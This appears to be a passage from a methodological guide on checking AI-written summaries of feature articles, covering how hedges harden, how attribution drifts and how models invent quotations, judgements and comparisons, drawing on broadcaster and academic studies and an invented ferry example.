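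Both results could be right, since one study measured the breadth of conclusions in summaries of abstracts and the other measured the certainty of rewritten sentences, with different models and comparison temperatures. If a model's most likely next word is the confident one, greedy decoding will choose it every time, whereas sampling will sometimes choose the hedge. In a summary that stays close to its source, the most likely words may be the abstract's own cautious ones. This is only a guess, since neither team measured breadth and certainty together. A temperature of 0 is no safeguard by itself, since Du and colleagues used it throughout and about two in five of the conditions in their summaries still became definite. Most chat products don't let users set the temperature, but a tester can easily try both greedy decoding and sampling through a model's programming interface.

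Asking for accuracy has mixed results. In Peters and Chin-Yee, a prompt telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. With DeepSeek, the number of medical summaries containing one rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its number fell from 31 to 24. The researchers suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that "inaccuracies" suggests wrong facts rather than overly broad conclusions.

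Instructions that mention certainty work better. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the average rate of distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Rises and falls in certainty became about equally common only when the instruction about certainty was included. Du and colleagues added a similar instruction, and the share of conditions that kept their original level of certainty in summaries rose from 43–46% to 56–63%. Such an instruction is therefore worth trying in a second round, but many hedges will probably still change.

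### Why claims become more certain

Summaries lose hedges partly because hedges take up words, but brevity isn't the only cause. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites raised certainty more often, but that news-style rewriting still had its own effect after they controlled for length. Even among news-style rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of cases.

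*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a study of the notes that AI agents store as memory, found that a hedge's position also affects whether it survives compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with the doubt in brackets and the other with the same doubt on a labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Two Claude models then compressed each note, along with seven others, into 25 or 12 words. Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 14.4% of the bracketed versions and 30.3% of the labelled ones. Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 40.8% and 56.1%, respectively. A repeat on Haiku with 60 new claims gave almost the same gap.

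Making the bracketed version longer with neutral words did not help, and the two versions differed little when the models could write longer summaries. The length limits were far tighter than in any ordinary summary, and Kwon made up the notes, so the percentages don't transfer to journalism. But feature writers often put their doubts in brackets or a trailing clause, so those asides should be on the item list.

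Another explanation is that models copy patterns in their training texts. A model asked to write like a newspaper may reproduce the exaggeration common in science journalism. The high rates for news rewriting fit this idea, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts. It also can't be the full explanation, because certainty changed in plain paraphrases too.

Human raters' preferences may also contribute. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of alternative answers, and raters may favour the answer that sounds confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which models became biased towards confident wording after this kind of training, but the link hasn't been tested for rewritten text such as summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee saw some support in their finding that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, overgeneralised less than most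 of the other new models. This evidence is weak because the models differed in many other ways.

Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between models' views on research claims and how the models changed the claims' certainty, so agreement with a claim doesn't seem to explain why a model strengthens it. Failure to recognise hedges doesn't fully explain the changes either. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 500 medical statements into five levels of certainty, it got 78.4% right, although it did worst on "possible". The same model kept the original level less than half the time when it summarised. *Generics in science communication* suggests that models may overuse generic statements because they rate them as too credible, but the evidence so far comes from models' answers to a survey, not from an analysis of their summaries.

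### Marking each claim

For each hedged claim on the item list, the tester looks for the same claim in the summary, however it is worded. If the claim isn't there, the tester marks it "absent" and leaves it out of the count, unless the summary needed it to avoid misleading the reader. If the claim is there, the tester copies both versions onto a separate sheet, with just enough context to make sense. Ideally, a second person compares them without knowing which came from the article.

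That person judges which version sounds more certain and which applies more widely, whether to people, places, periods or conditions. A claim is "kept" if there is no real difference, "hardened" if the summary's version is more certain or broader, and "weakened" if it is less certain or narrower. If a claim has become more certain but narrower, or less certain but broader, the tester should record the two changes separately.

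The table shows how this works for "the cut may have delayed repairs", with invented summary wordings.

| Wording in the summary | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cut possibly delayed repairs | Kept | A different word, but the same degree of doubt |
| The cut probably delayed repairs | Hardened | A possibility has become a likelihood |
| The cut delayed repairs | Hardened | The doubt has gone |
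| Council cuts may have delayed repairs to ferries | Hardened | Still uncertain, but one cut and one boat have become several |
| It is just conceivable that the cut delayed repairs | Weakened | The writer thought it more plausible than that |
| After the cut, repairs were late | Borderline | States no cause, but many readers will infer one |
| Repairs were late | Absent | The claim about the cut has gone |

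Borderline cases are common, as the weak agreement among the 129 raters suggests. It helps to label each change as slight or clear and count the two separately. A change from "may" to "could" is hardly worth debating. Clear changes, such as "may have delayed" becoming "delayed", are the ones to correct first.

The list should also include a few claims that the article makes without a hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the certainty of about 20% of the research sentences that were already firm, so "the log shows" could become "the log proves beyond doubt". A summary can also add "reportedly" to a firm claim, which matters in an investigation where the reporter has seen the documents.

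A summary can keep a hedge word but attach it to a different claim, so looking only for hedge words is not enough. "The cut delayed repairs, which may have angered passengers" has as many hedges as the original, but the doubt now applies to the passengers' anger, and the article's uncertain claim that the cut delayed repairs is stated as fact. One hedge can also cover several claims. If a sentence in the summary begins "The writer suspects that", the claims in the rest of that sentence may not need their own hedges, though a new sentence usually does.

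For each summary, the tester counts how many of the claims that reappeared received each mark. A 200-word summary may repeat only four or five hedged claims, so one hardened claim can produce a rate of 20% or 25%. The five summaries of an article together give perhaps 20 or 25 comparisons, enough to notice a strong tendency but too few to rank two similar models. The tester should also note which claims change in all five, because an editor will probably have to restore those hedges by hand.

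## Checking attribution: is an interpretation still someone's?

In the ferry passage, "Pell believes it was revenge" is both a hedge and an attribution. A check on hedges would catch a summary that changed this to "The cut was revenge". It would miss "Islanders believe the cut was revenge", which is just as tentative but attributes one woman's grievance to the whole island.

### Four ways a claim can belong to someone

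A direct quotation gives a speaker's exact words in quotation marks. Reported speech paraphrases the speaker and adds a tag such as "says" or "believes". A claim can also be the writer's own judgement, which the writer sometimes signals with "I" but often only with an adjective. When the ferry passage mentions the council's "four hundred uninformative words", "uninformative" is the writer's opinion.

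A writer can also voice a source's view in the narration, with no quotation marks and no tag. Suppose the ferry feature continued like this:

> Pell put down the phone. The council had never forgiven her for the bridge. It would let the island starve before it paid for an engine.

Grammatically, the writer is asserting the last two sentences. Most readers will take them as Pell's thoughts, because they come straight after her phone call and exaggerate the way an angry person would. Literary scholars call this free indirect discourse. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (2026), a dataset for testing software that finds direct speech and thought in fiction, warns that even these direct forms are hard to identify by punctuation. Novelists sometimes leave out the quotation marks, and tags like "she said" introduce paraphrases as well as exact words. Feature writers use many of the same techniques.

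Free indirect discourse is the hardest of the four to summarise. It has no tag to copy, and a short summary usually drops the neighbouring sentences that hint at whose view it is. Ordinary fact-checking can also miss the mistake, because someone who checks whether the article supports "The council never forgave Pell for the bridge" will find almost the same sentence there and pass it. Even an extractive summary can present Pell's resentment as the magazine's finding if it copies the sentence without its context.

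### Three ways attribution fails

A summary can drop the speaker, so that an opinion reads as fact, as in "The cut was revenge".

A summary can attribute a view to the wrong person. For example, "Arkwright believes the cut was revenge" would suggest that Arkwright, who looked after the engine, takes Pell's side, when he actually blames her.

A summary can also attribute the view to the publication. "According to the magazine, the council cut the subsidy out of revenge" makes Pell's accusation sound like the reporter's own finding. This can also harm the publication, which may have to defend a claim it never made.

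The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the mistakes AI assistants make with news, covers all three. It also warns against vague attribution and misleading descriptions of speakers. In one example, Perplexity attributed a remark about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that the speaker was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. The label may be accurate, but readers most need to know about the family tie to judge the remark.

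### What the broadcasters measured

The most detailed evidence on attribution in AI answers about news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

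Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialization and context. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

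Significant problems in separating opinion from fact were much rarer, at 6%, and the four assistants did about equally well. Including minor problems, the study's raw counts bring the total to about one answer in four. The errors often involved the broadcasters' own journalism, which the assistants had used as a source in 107 of the 176 significant cases.

The share of answers with significant opinion problems ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so the counts ranged from one or two to about twenty. The EBU suggests several possible reasons, including the assistants' weaker command of some languages and differences in how strictly journalists applied the scale. The range is a good reason not to rely on a single rater, but it doesn't show which languages the assistants handle worst.

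To answer the questions in this study, an assistant had to search the web, choose sources and combine them, so it had more chances to mix up speakers than a model summarising one supplied article. But a news answer may need to mention only one or two opinions, whereas a profile can depend on a dozen. The rate for features could therefore be higher or lower than 6%. The study also had no human-written answers for comparison, and the raters worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their journalism.

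Xia and colleagues' browser summaries are closer to the task of summarizing an article, since each had a single article as its source. The share of sentences that attributed a claim to the wrong person or group was also about 6%, but the similarity is a coincidence because the earlier figure is a share of whole answers.

### How the assistants lost track of speakers

In several of the broadcasters' cases, the AI presented an opinion as fact. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, it replied that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. An interview may name the speaker only at the top, so a model that takes one answer from the middle can easily leave the name out. The same problem arises in long profiles when a single "she says" covers several paragraphs.

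Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This presented the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected, as fact. The mistake is easy to miss because the answer sounds like a neutral description of a formula.

Attributing a view to the wrong person can change how much weight it carries. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". In an answer for the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly named her. The difference matters because a minister may have a more direct interest than a president in defending the agreement.

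Matching statements to speakers is an old problem in automatic summarisation. *SumREN* (2022) treated summarising reported speech in news as a separate task. Its method extracted the statements and then summarised them, which gave more factual results than summarising the article in response to a query. But the team still needed to improve how the system identified speakers, for example when an article refers to the same person by name, by title and as "she".

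In other cases, the assistants attributed a source's view to the broadcaster that had reported it. Asked by the Swedish broadcaster SVT whether Orbán was a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources", argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to forest fires around Los Angeles, when the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with a financial economist's view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia.

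The wording of the questions may have encouraged these mistakes. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to "Use SVT sources where possible" by mentioning the broadcaster's name without using its articles. Someone who pastes in a feature and asks for a summary gives the model no such cue, but the pasted text often includes the magazine's name, and a summary that begins "The magazine reports" can easily go on to attribute everyone's opinions to the magazine.

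### Earlier and later tests

The BBC had run a similar study on its own, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), using answers from December 2024. Its journalists found 23 cases in which an assistant, citing the BBC, presented a commentator's opinion or only one side of a debate as fact. These made up 10% of the answers that cited the BBC, and more than half came from Perplexity.

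In one case, ChatGPT and Copilot both described proposed limits on access to assisted dying as "strict", citing the BBC. The word came from Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had introduced the bill. This kind of error is easy to miss because "strict" looks like a plain description, and readers will only find out that it was Leadbeater's word if they go back to the article. In another case, Perplexity attributed the phrase "passive, slow and disjointed", about the early response to the pandemic in Wales, to the report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, when a lawyer for bereaved families had said it. The answer presented one party's argument as an official finding, which could be a serious mistake in a summary of an investigation.

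The BBC compared its results from the two rounds and found that significant problems in separating opinion from fact had fallen from 12% of answers to 3%. The assistants had probably improved, even though the second round used free versions and the first had used paid versions of at least three of the four. But the questions were different, and the second set was less likely to include fast-moving stories. The counts are also small, about 43 of 362 answers in the first round and 7 of 237 in the second.

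There appears to have been no 2026 round. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July event in Geneva, still gave the October 2025 figures. All four assistants have changed since then, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often current products make them.

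Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a newer test of how AI tools respond to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based the questions on those stories. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. That is encouraging, but the test didn't measure attribution, and a model that rejects propaganda can still leave out who holds a reasonable opinion.

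### When the documents are supplied

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave the tools the documents to use, which is closer to how a summary is made. They collected 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM questions about sets of 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, got only the two smaller sets because it limited uploads.

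Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. The tools rarely invented people or numbers. A common problem was what Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, in which an opinion gradually stops being attributed to the person who holds it. For example, a senator's view from a hearing became an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes the tools used a phrase such as "is seen as" to mark a claim as an opinion, but didn't identify whose opinion it was.

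One person labelled all the answers, which covered a single topic, so the percentages are rough. The 12 answers also include other kinds of errors, such as unsupported remarks about a document's intended audience. Still, attribution drift appeared in all three tools, which suggests that supplying the text doesn't prevent it. NotebookLM's citations may have helped, but the tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents, so the study can't separate these causes.

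### How many words does an attribution need?

Attributions can be very short, so even a short summary has room for them. The table adds different attributions to a ten-word sentence from the flawed summary. They don't need to introduce Pell again because her name and job appear earlier in the summary.

| Wording | Extra words | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was revenge for her campaign against the bridge | 0 | No, the opinion reads as fact |
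| The cut was allegedly revenge for her campaign against the bridge | 1 | No, readers can't tell who alleges it |
| Pell calls the cut revenge for her campaign against the bridge | 1 | Yes |
| The cut is seen as revenge for her campaign against the bridge | 2 | No, it could be anyone's view |
| Pell believes the cut was revenge for her campaign against the bridge | 2 | Yes |

"Is seen as" is no shorter than "Pell believes" and is less informative. Someone the summary hasn't mentioned needs a few more words, such as "the boat's mechanic says". A description like this is often more useful than a name, because readers learn how the person would know. Five attributions of two to four words each would take up 10 to 20 words of a 200-word summary. If there is no room for that, leaving out an opinion is usually better than keeping it without saying whose it is.

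The broadcasters' results are weak evidence that length isn't the main cause. They generally found Copilot's answers shorter and ChatGPT's longer, yet 5.9% of Copilot's answers had significant opinion problems, compared with 7.5% of ChatGPT's. The difference is small, and longer answers have room for more of these problems.

The verb matters too. "Arkwright says Pell stopped caring" leaves open whether he is right, while "Arkwright points out that Pell stopped caring" treats his explanation as true even though it names him. "Reveals" and "notes" have the same effect. "Claims" often suggests that the speaker is wrong. "Says" is usually the safest choice for a spoken opinion.

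A summary can state a claim without attribution if the article treats it as settled and informed people don't dispute it. If a historian in a feature mentions that the First World War ended in 1918, adding "according to the historian" would create needless doubt. A summary can also state facts that the writer has established, such as the inspector's instruction in the ferry log. An official source isn't enough reason to drop the attribution. In the tariff case, the White House was describing its own policy.

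The Dutch broadcaster NOS complained that assistants presented statements by climate experts as if NOS had reported them as facts. The complaint is fair for experts' opinions and new estimates, but weaker for a well-established finding, such as that human activity is warming the climate. Attributing that finding to one scientist would make it sound like her personal view and understate how certain it is.

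In an essay, nearly every claim may be the writer's own judgement, and repeating "she argues" in every sentence of the summary would be tedious. An opening such as "In this essay, the novelist argues that" can cover a paragraph, if it's still clear when the summary moves from her argument to facts or to someone else's view.

### Asking who holds each view

The tester first checks the article's main interpretations and who holds them, which are already on the item list. The tester then marks every other interpretive sentence in the summary. Explanations, motives, predictions and value judgements count, as do single adjectives like "strict". For each one, the tester asks who specifically made the claim, a question Hagar and colleagues recommend to journalists. The tester must find the answer in the article rather than assume what seems likely.

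The tester writes down that person's name before checking whom the summary credits with the claim, because a plausible name in the summary is easy to accept. The table applies this to invented summary sentences about the ferry.

| Sentence in the summary | Who holds this view in the article | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pell believes the council wanted revenge | Pell | Kept |
| The council wanted revenge | Pell | Speaker dropped |
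| Arkwright believes the council wanted revenge | Pell | Wrong person |
| The magazine accuses the council of taking revenge | Pell | Given to the publication |
| Some say Pell stopped caring about the boat | Arkwright | Vague |
| The council sent an uninformative reply | The writer | Speaker dropped, but slight |
| The island has lost its soul | Nobody | Unsupported addition |

The "uninformative" example is a minor error because readers will probably assume that the judgement is the article writer's. Leaving out the speaker is more serious when the opinion is a source's, because the same assumption will lead readers to think that the writer agrees with it.

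Putting "she thought" in front of a sentence from the article helps identify free indirect discourse. "She thought the council had never forgiven her" fits the scene with the telephone. The rest of the article can also show whose view the sentence expresses. The writer of the ferry feature finds a log that weakens the case against the council, so she is unlikely to be making Pell's accusation in her own voice. If two readers still disagree and the writer isn't available, the tester can accept a summary that attributes the claim to either person, but not one that states it as fact.

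Asking the model which passage supports each sentence can speed up the search, as long as the tester asks after the model has written the summary. The tester still has to read the passage and enough of the text before it to identify the speaker. A link to the right paragraph doesn't prove that the summary names the right person, as ChatGPT's answer about the minerals deal shows.

The tester separately counts errors in interpretations that weren't on the item list. If the tester can't find anyone in the article who holds one of these interpretations, the model probably added it.

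## Checking for additions: invented quotations, comparisons and flourishes

A summary can add an interpretation that nobody in the article holds, or quotations, adjectives, motives, comparisons and morals that the article doesn't support. None of these additions can be on the item list, so the tester has to start from the summary and check its contents against the article.

The flawed ferry summary contains all of these except a comparison, such as "Unlike most island ferries, Pell's boat relied on public money". The "second marriage" quotation is invented. "Beloved" is a judgement that nobody in the passage makes. "Hid" gives Pell a motive for her silence. The sentence about the lost lifeline ends with a flourish.

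### Quotations that nobody gave

Readers take words in quotation marks to be exactly what someone said. The EBU's toolkit therefore requires quotations to be more precise than paraphrases, and notes that attributing exact words to a person can bring legal liability.

In the broadcasters' study of AI answers to news questions, 1,053 answers contained a direct quotation, and journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. Individual broadcasters' figures ranged from 2% to 25%. The 12% includes real quotations credited to the wrong speaker as well as invented or altered ones, and the EBU doesn't report them separately.

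The clearest inventions came when the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike. The answer included quotations attributed to the Unite union and the city council that the BBC couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else. It also altered a real quotation from Sharon Graham, the union's general secretary, changing "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". This would be nearly acceptable as a paraphrase, although compensation is narrower than mitigation, but the quotation marks attribute milder, more bureaucratic words to Graham than the ones she used.

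Other alterations changed the meaning. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity quoted the Parliament as saying that the criteria "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a finding that Türkiye had not met them.

ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". He actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought this probably caused the mistake. A summary of a profile could similarly replace a remark in the article with a well-known version of it.

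For a model, a quotation mark is a token like any other, and nothing makes it copy the next words from the article.

Summaries can also copy wording without quotation marks. NPR complained that Perplexity had mixed copied and paraphrased wording without marking which was which, and said this could count as plagiarism. The problem is less serious in a summary of a single named article, because readers know which article is being summarized, but they still can't tell whether a striking phrase came from the writer, a source or the model.

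### Added judgements and closing morals

An AI summary can editorialize by adding a single word. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked ChatGPT how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, and ChatGPT replied that he often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods". It credited this judgment to RTBF, which hadn't made it or used either adjective, though many economists might agree with it.

The journalists found 141 significant cases of editorialization in the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' own content, or 6%. Gemini's rate was 11%. The EBU counted only views that readers might blame on the participating broadcaster, so the answers probably contained more editorialization.

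Some of the complaints are debatable. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to "positive developments" in an answer about climate change, because people disagree about which measures are good. That objection is fair but strict. The German broadcaster ARD objected when Gemini wrote that rapidly cutting emissions to zero is "necessary" to slow climate change. This is mostly a claim about what would work, which scientists can test, rather than a value judgement. If ARD's articles don't contain it, it is an unsupported addition, but calling it an opinion goes too far. A tester should record unsupported facts and added opinions separately, because citing a source may fix an unsupported fact but can't make the model's opinion the writer's.

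Added judgements often appear at the end of an answer. ChatGPT ended its tariff answer for Radio France by concluding that the tariffs "were justified by exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method" and reflected a protectionist approach that had drawn "fierce criticism". The sentence had no citation, and because almost everything before it came from Radio France, readers could easily take the conclusion for the broadcaster's own.

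Many feature articles end without a verdict. The profile of the clinics' founder ends with an old ledger and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. If a summary closes with "His story is a reminder that success has a price", it adds a moral that the writer chose not to draw.

This may be happening less often. Editorialization fell between the BBC's two rounds of testing, and the answers seemed to contain fewer opinionated conclusions, though the EBU calls that impression anecdotal.

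### Causes and motives

A summary has to join facts that an article keeps apart, and many joining words also imply that one fact explains the other. For example, "The council cut the subsidy. The ferry stopped three years later" leaves the cause open. A summary might smooth this into "The ferry stopped after the council cut the subsidy", which hints that the cut was the cause, and then change "after" to "because", which states it.

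Copilot made a connection of this sort in an answer for the German broadcaster ZDF. It linked Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump with the argument over whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, implying that the argument caused the resignation. The EBU found no evidence for this in Copilot's answer or on the public record. In another answer, ChatGPT blamed a fall in the US stock market on Trump's escalating tariffs. Radio-Canada's journalist replied that the trigger was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025, not the dispute with Canada and Mexico. This error is smaller, since tariffs were the cause either way, but an investigation may depend on such a distinction.

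Adding a motive is riskier because it makes a claim about what a person intended. Perplexity wrote that Trump had calculated the tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", a description that appears in neither of the ZDF articles it cited. An invented motive could do more harm to a private person like Dorothy Pell. The ferry feature's writer knows only that she appears to have told none of her passengers about the inspector. The word "hid" accuses her of deliberate concealment, though she may have been ashamed, or grieving, or planning to pay for the engine the following year.

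### Comparisons and commitments that the document lacks

In 2026, Katryna Peart published tests of AI systems on civic documents that found additions on a larger scale. The blog post *Narrative Flattening*, named after Peart's term for the problem, quotes the findings at length.

One document was a commemorative report from Newark, New Jersey. Peart asked each system to compare the city's initiative with similar programmes in the region, using only the report. ChatGPT replied that the initiative stood out from "traditional anniversary programmes" and "typical county-level commemorations". The report contains neither category, so it could not support the comparison, even if every detail about Newark was correct.

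Peart then gave Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude the 2023–2027 plan of Somerset Council, an English authority formed from five others. The plan describes no other authority, but ChatGPT contrasted Somerset with "more fragmented models", and Copilot added that rural inequality "is less prominent in many urban unitary authorities".

Peart's question invited these answers because it asked for a comparison that couldn't be made from the documents. The correct reply was that the documents had no information about other places. A model has less reason to compare when it is only asked for a summary. But people also ask follow-up questions about an article they have just had summarised, such as whether its findings are unusual, and the same thing could happen then.

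In the Somerset plan, the council said it would "strive to develop an inclusive culture", but gave no targets, dates or explanation of how. Peart also found that all four models turned aspirations like this into bulleted lists of commitments. Bullet points usually start with the thing promised, so "strive to" is easy to drop. Without it, the aspirations sounded more certain, and the list format also made them look more precise. Copilot joined fragments of three separate passages to list commitments to "co-design" and "fair access", phrases that appear nowhere in the plan.

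ChatGPT also described the "main tensions" in the council's reorganisation, although the plan never uses the word. That alone is weak evidence of an addition, since "tensions" could fairly summarise disputes described in other terms. But Peart objects that the plan doesn't present the merger that way at all. If so, ChatGPT added a conflict, perhaps because accounts of mergers often include one.

According to Peart, the systems also softened documents written to hold an institution to account by adding talk of balance and healing, which the originals had explicitly rejected. This would seriously distort a summary of an investigation, but Peart doesn't quote an example in the post.

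Peart chose all of these examples to illustrate a problem. *Narrative Flattening* doesn't give the model versions or the number of sound answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the examples.

### Measuring framing

A summary can add something to an article even when no single word is clearly wrong. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give the example of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human summary reported that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. One system wrote that the country had been hit by "a growing scandal". Both could fit the facts, but the second pushes readers towards a reaction and leaves out the study.

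Pastorino and Moosavi looked for framing in 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems from 2024 or earlier, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA. They counted a summary as framed if it gave the story a recognisable interpretation, whether by its wording, by assigning blame or by what it stressed and left out. Three OpenAI models labelled every summary, and the majority label was used. A linguistics expert independently labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful ones.

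The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels. They also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for both kinds of error. If the models label a proportion p of a system's summaries as framed, its estimated framing rate is

FR = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p).

This estimate can't fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, so it makes the systems look more alike than the raw labels do. It also assumes that the labelling models make the same mistakes on everyone's writing. The experts checked only machine-written summaries, so the correction may fit human-written ones less well.

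The human summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate for political news, and many did for health and science. Older, smaller systems often had lower rates than the human writers, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that some of these systems' summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Systems with extra training on the BBC summaries framed less than the same systems without it, which suggests that framing depends partly on a model's training examples.

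The human standard here is a single sentence in the BBC's house style, which shows how one broadcaster introduces news. A 200-word summary of a feature has far more room for both balancing details and loaded words. The labels also describe only the summary, so the study would count "scandal" as framing even if the BBC article itself treated the meat as a scandal and the word was faithful. This matters more for features, which usually have a deliberate frame. A completely neutral summary of an angry essay has lost something, so the tester should check whether the summary's frame matches the writer's.

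### How often sources fail to support a claim

The largest recent count of unsupported claims concerns Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear above some search results with links to web pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the answers into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the full text of the pages that the Overview cited. Two people re-examined 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

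The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but its own source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. About 42% of Overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7% of them more than half the claims lacked support.

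The true rate may be lower because the team didn't collect posts and videos from social platforms, which many Overviews cite. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to roughly 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures also failed only because the web pages had changed before the team saved them.

The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied had a higher proportion of sentences, 14.7%, that the article neither confirmed nor refuted. That doesn't show that browsers add twice as much as Google's search page, because a sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it lacks support. If every sentence contained two claims, and each claim independently had a 7% chance of being an addition, about 13.5% of sentences (1 − 0.93²) would contain at least one addition. Testers comparing their results with a published figure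 should first check whether it counts sentences, claims or whole answers.

### True additions and useful background

One of the unsupported claims in the Google study was that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. This may well be true, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

Adding a fact is a bigger problem when the summary covers a single article, because readers will credit the fact to the article's writer. If a summary of the founder's profile adds the lawsuit that the profile left out, readers who quote it as the writer's reporting will be wrong about the source, even though the fact is correct.

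Added background can also be out of date. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz the German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg the head of NATO after both men had left those posts. If a feature mentions only "the chancellor", an AI summarizing it could easily add the wrong name.

Even so, banning every addition would make some summaries worse, because an article for specialists may leave terms unexplained. Under the EBU's toolkit, a good answer should explain the key people and concepts, and clearly separate what comes from a source from what the assistant adds in its own voice. Those standards are for answering questions, but they suggest a workable rule for summaries. A background gloss is acceptable if it only identifies or defines something the article mentions, informed people wouldn't dispute it, it was correct when the article appeared, and it doesn't favour anyone in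 the story. Square brackets or a separate note would show readers that it didn't come from the article.

By this rule, a summary can call the Sensex an Indian stock index. But if the ferry summary described the subsidy cut as "part of a nationwide squeeze on council budgets", that should count as an unsupported addition, even if it is true and current. The writer didn't include it, and although it looks like neutral background, it gives the council an innocent reason for the cut in a story where the reason is in dispute.

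### Tracing the summary back to the article

The tester first numbers the sentences in the summary and splits each into its claims. "She hid an inspector's warning from her passengers" contains three: an inspector warned her, she didn't tell the passengers, and she meant to keep it from them. Beside each claim, the tester writes down the passage that supports it. If the support comes from several passages, the tester has to check that they belong together, because the commitment to "co-design" and "fair access" that Copilot reported also came from fragments of a real document.

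The tester then reads the summary a second time to check single words. A sentence can seem well supported while one adjective in it isn't, and splitting a text into claims tends to lose such details. In a sample of 100 Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that their automatic splitter had missed about 17% of the facts. The tester underlines every adjective and adverb that expresses a judgement, every word that explains or compares (such as "because", "after", "despite", "led to", "unlike" and "more than"), and every quotation mark. Phrases near the end of a sentence that begin with "reflecting" or "highlighting" are especially suspect, because they often introduce the model's own interpretation.

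Quotations are the easiest to check. The tester searches the article for four or five consecutive words from the quotation, and tries a shorter phrase if nothing turns up, because curly apostrophes and line breaks can prevent a match. After finding the passage, the tester compares the whole quotation with it word by word and confirms the speaker. If the article and summary are in different languages, someone who reads both languages has to judge the translation.

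The table applies both readings to some of the wording in the flawed ferry summary.

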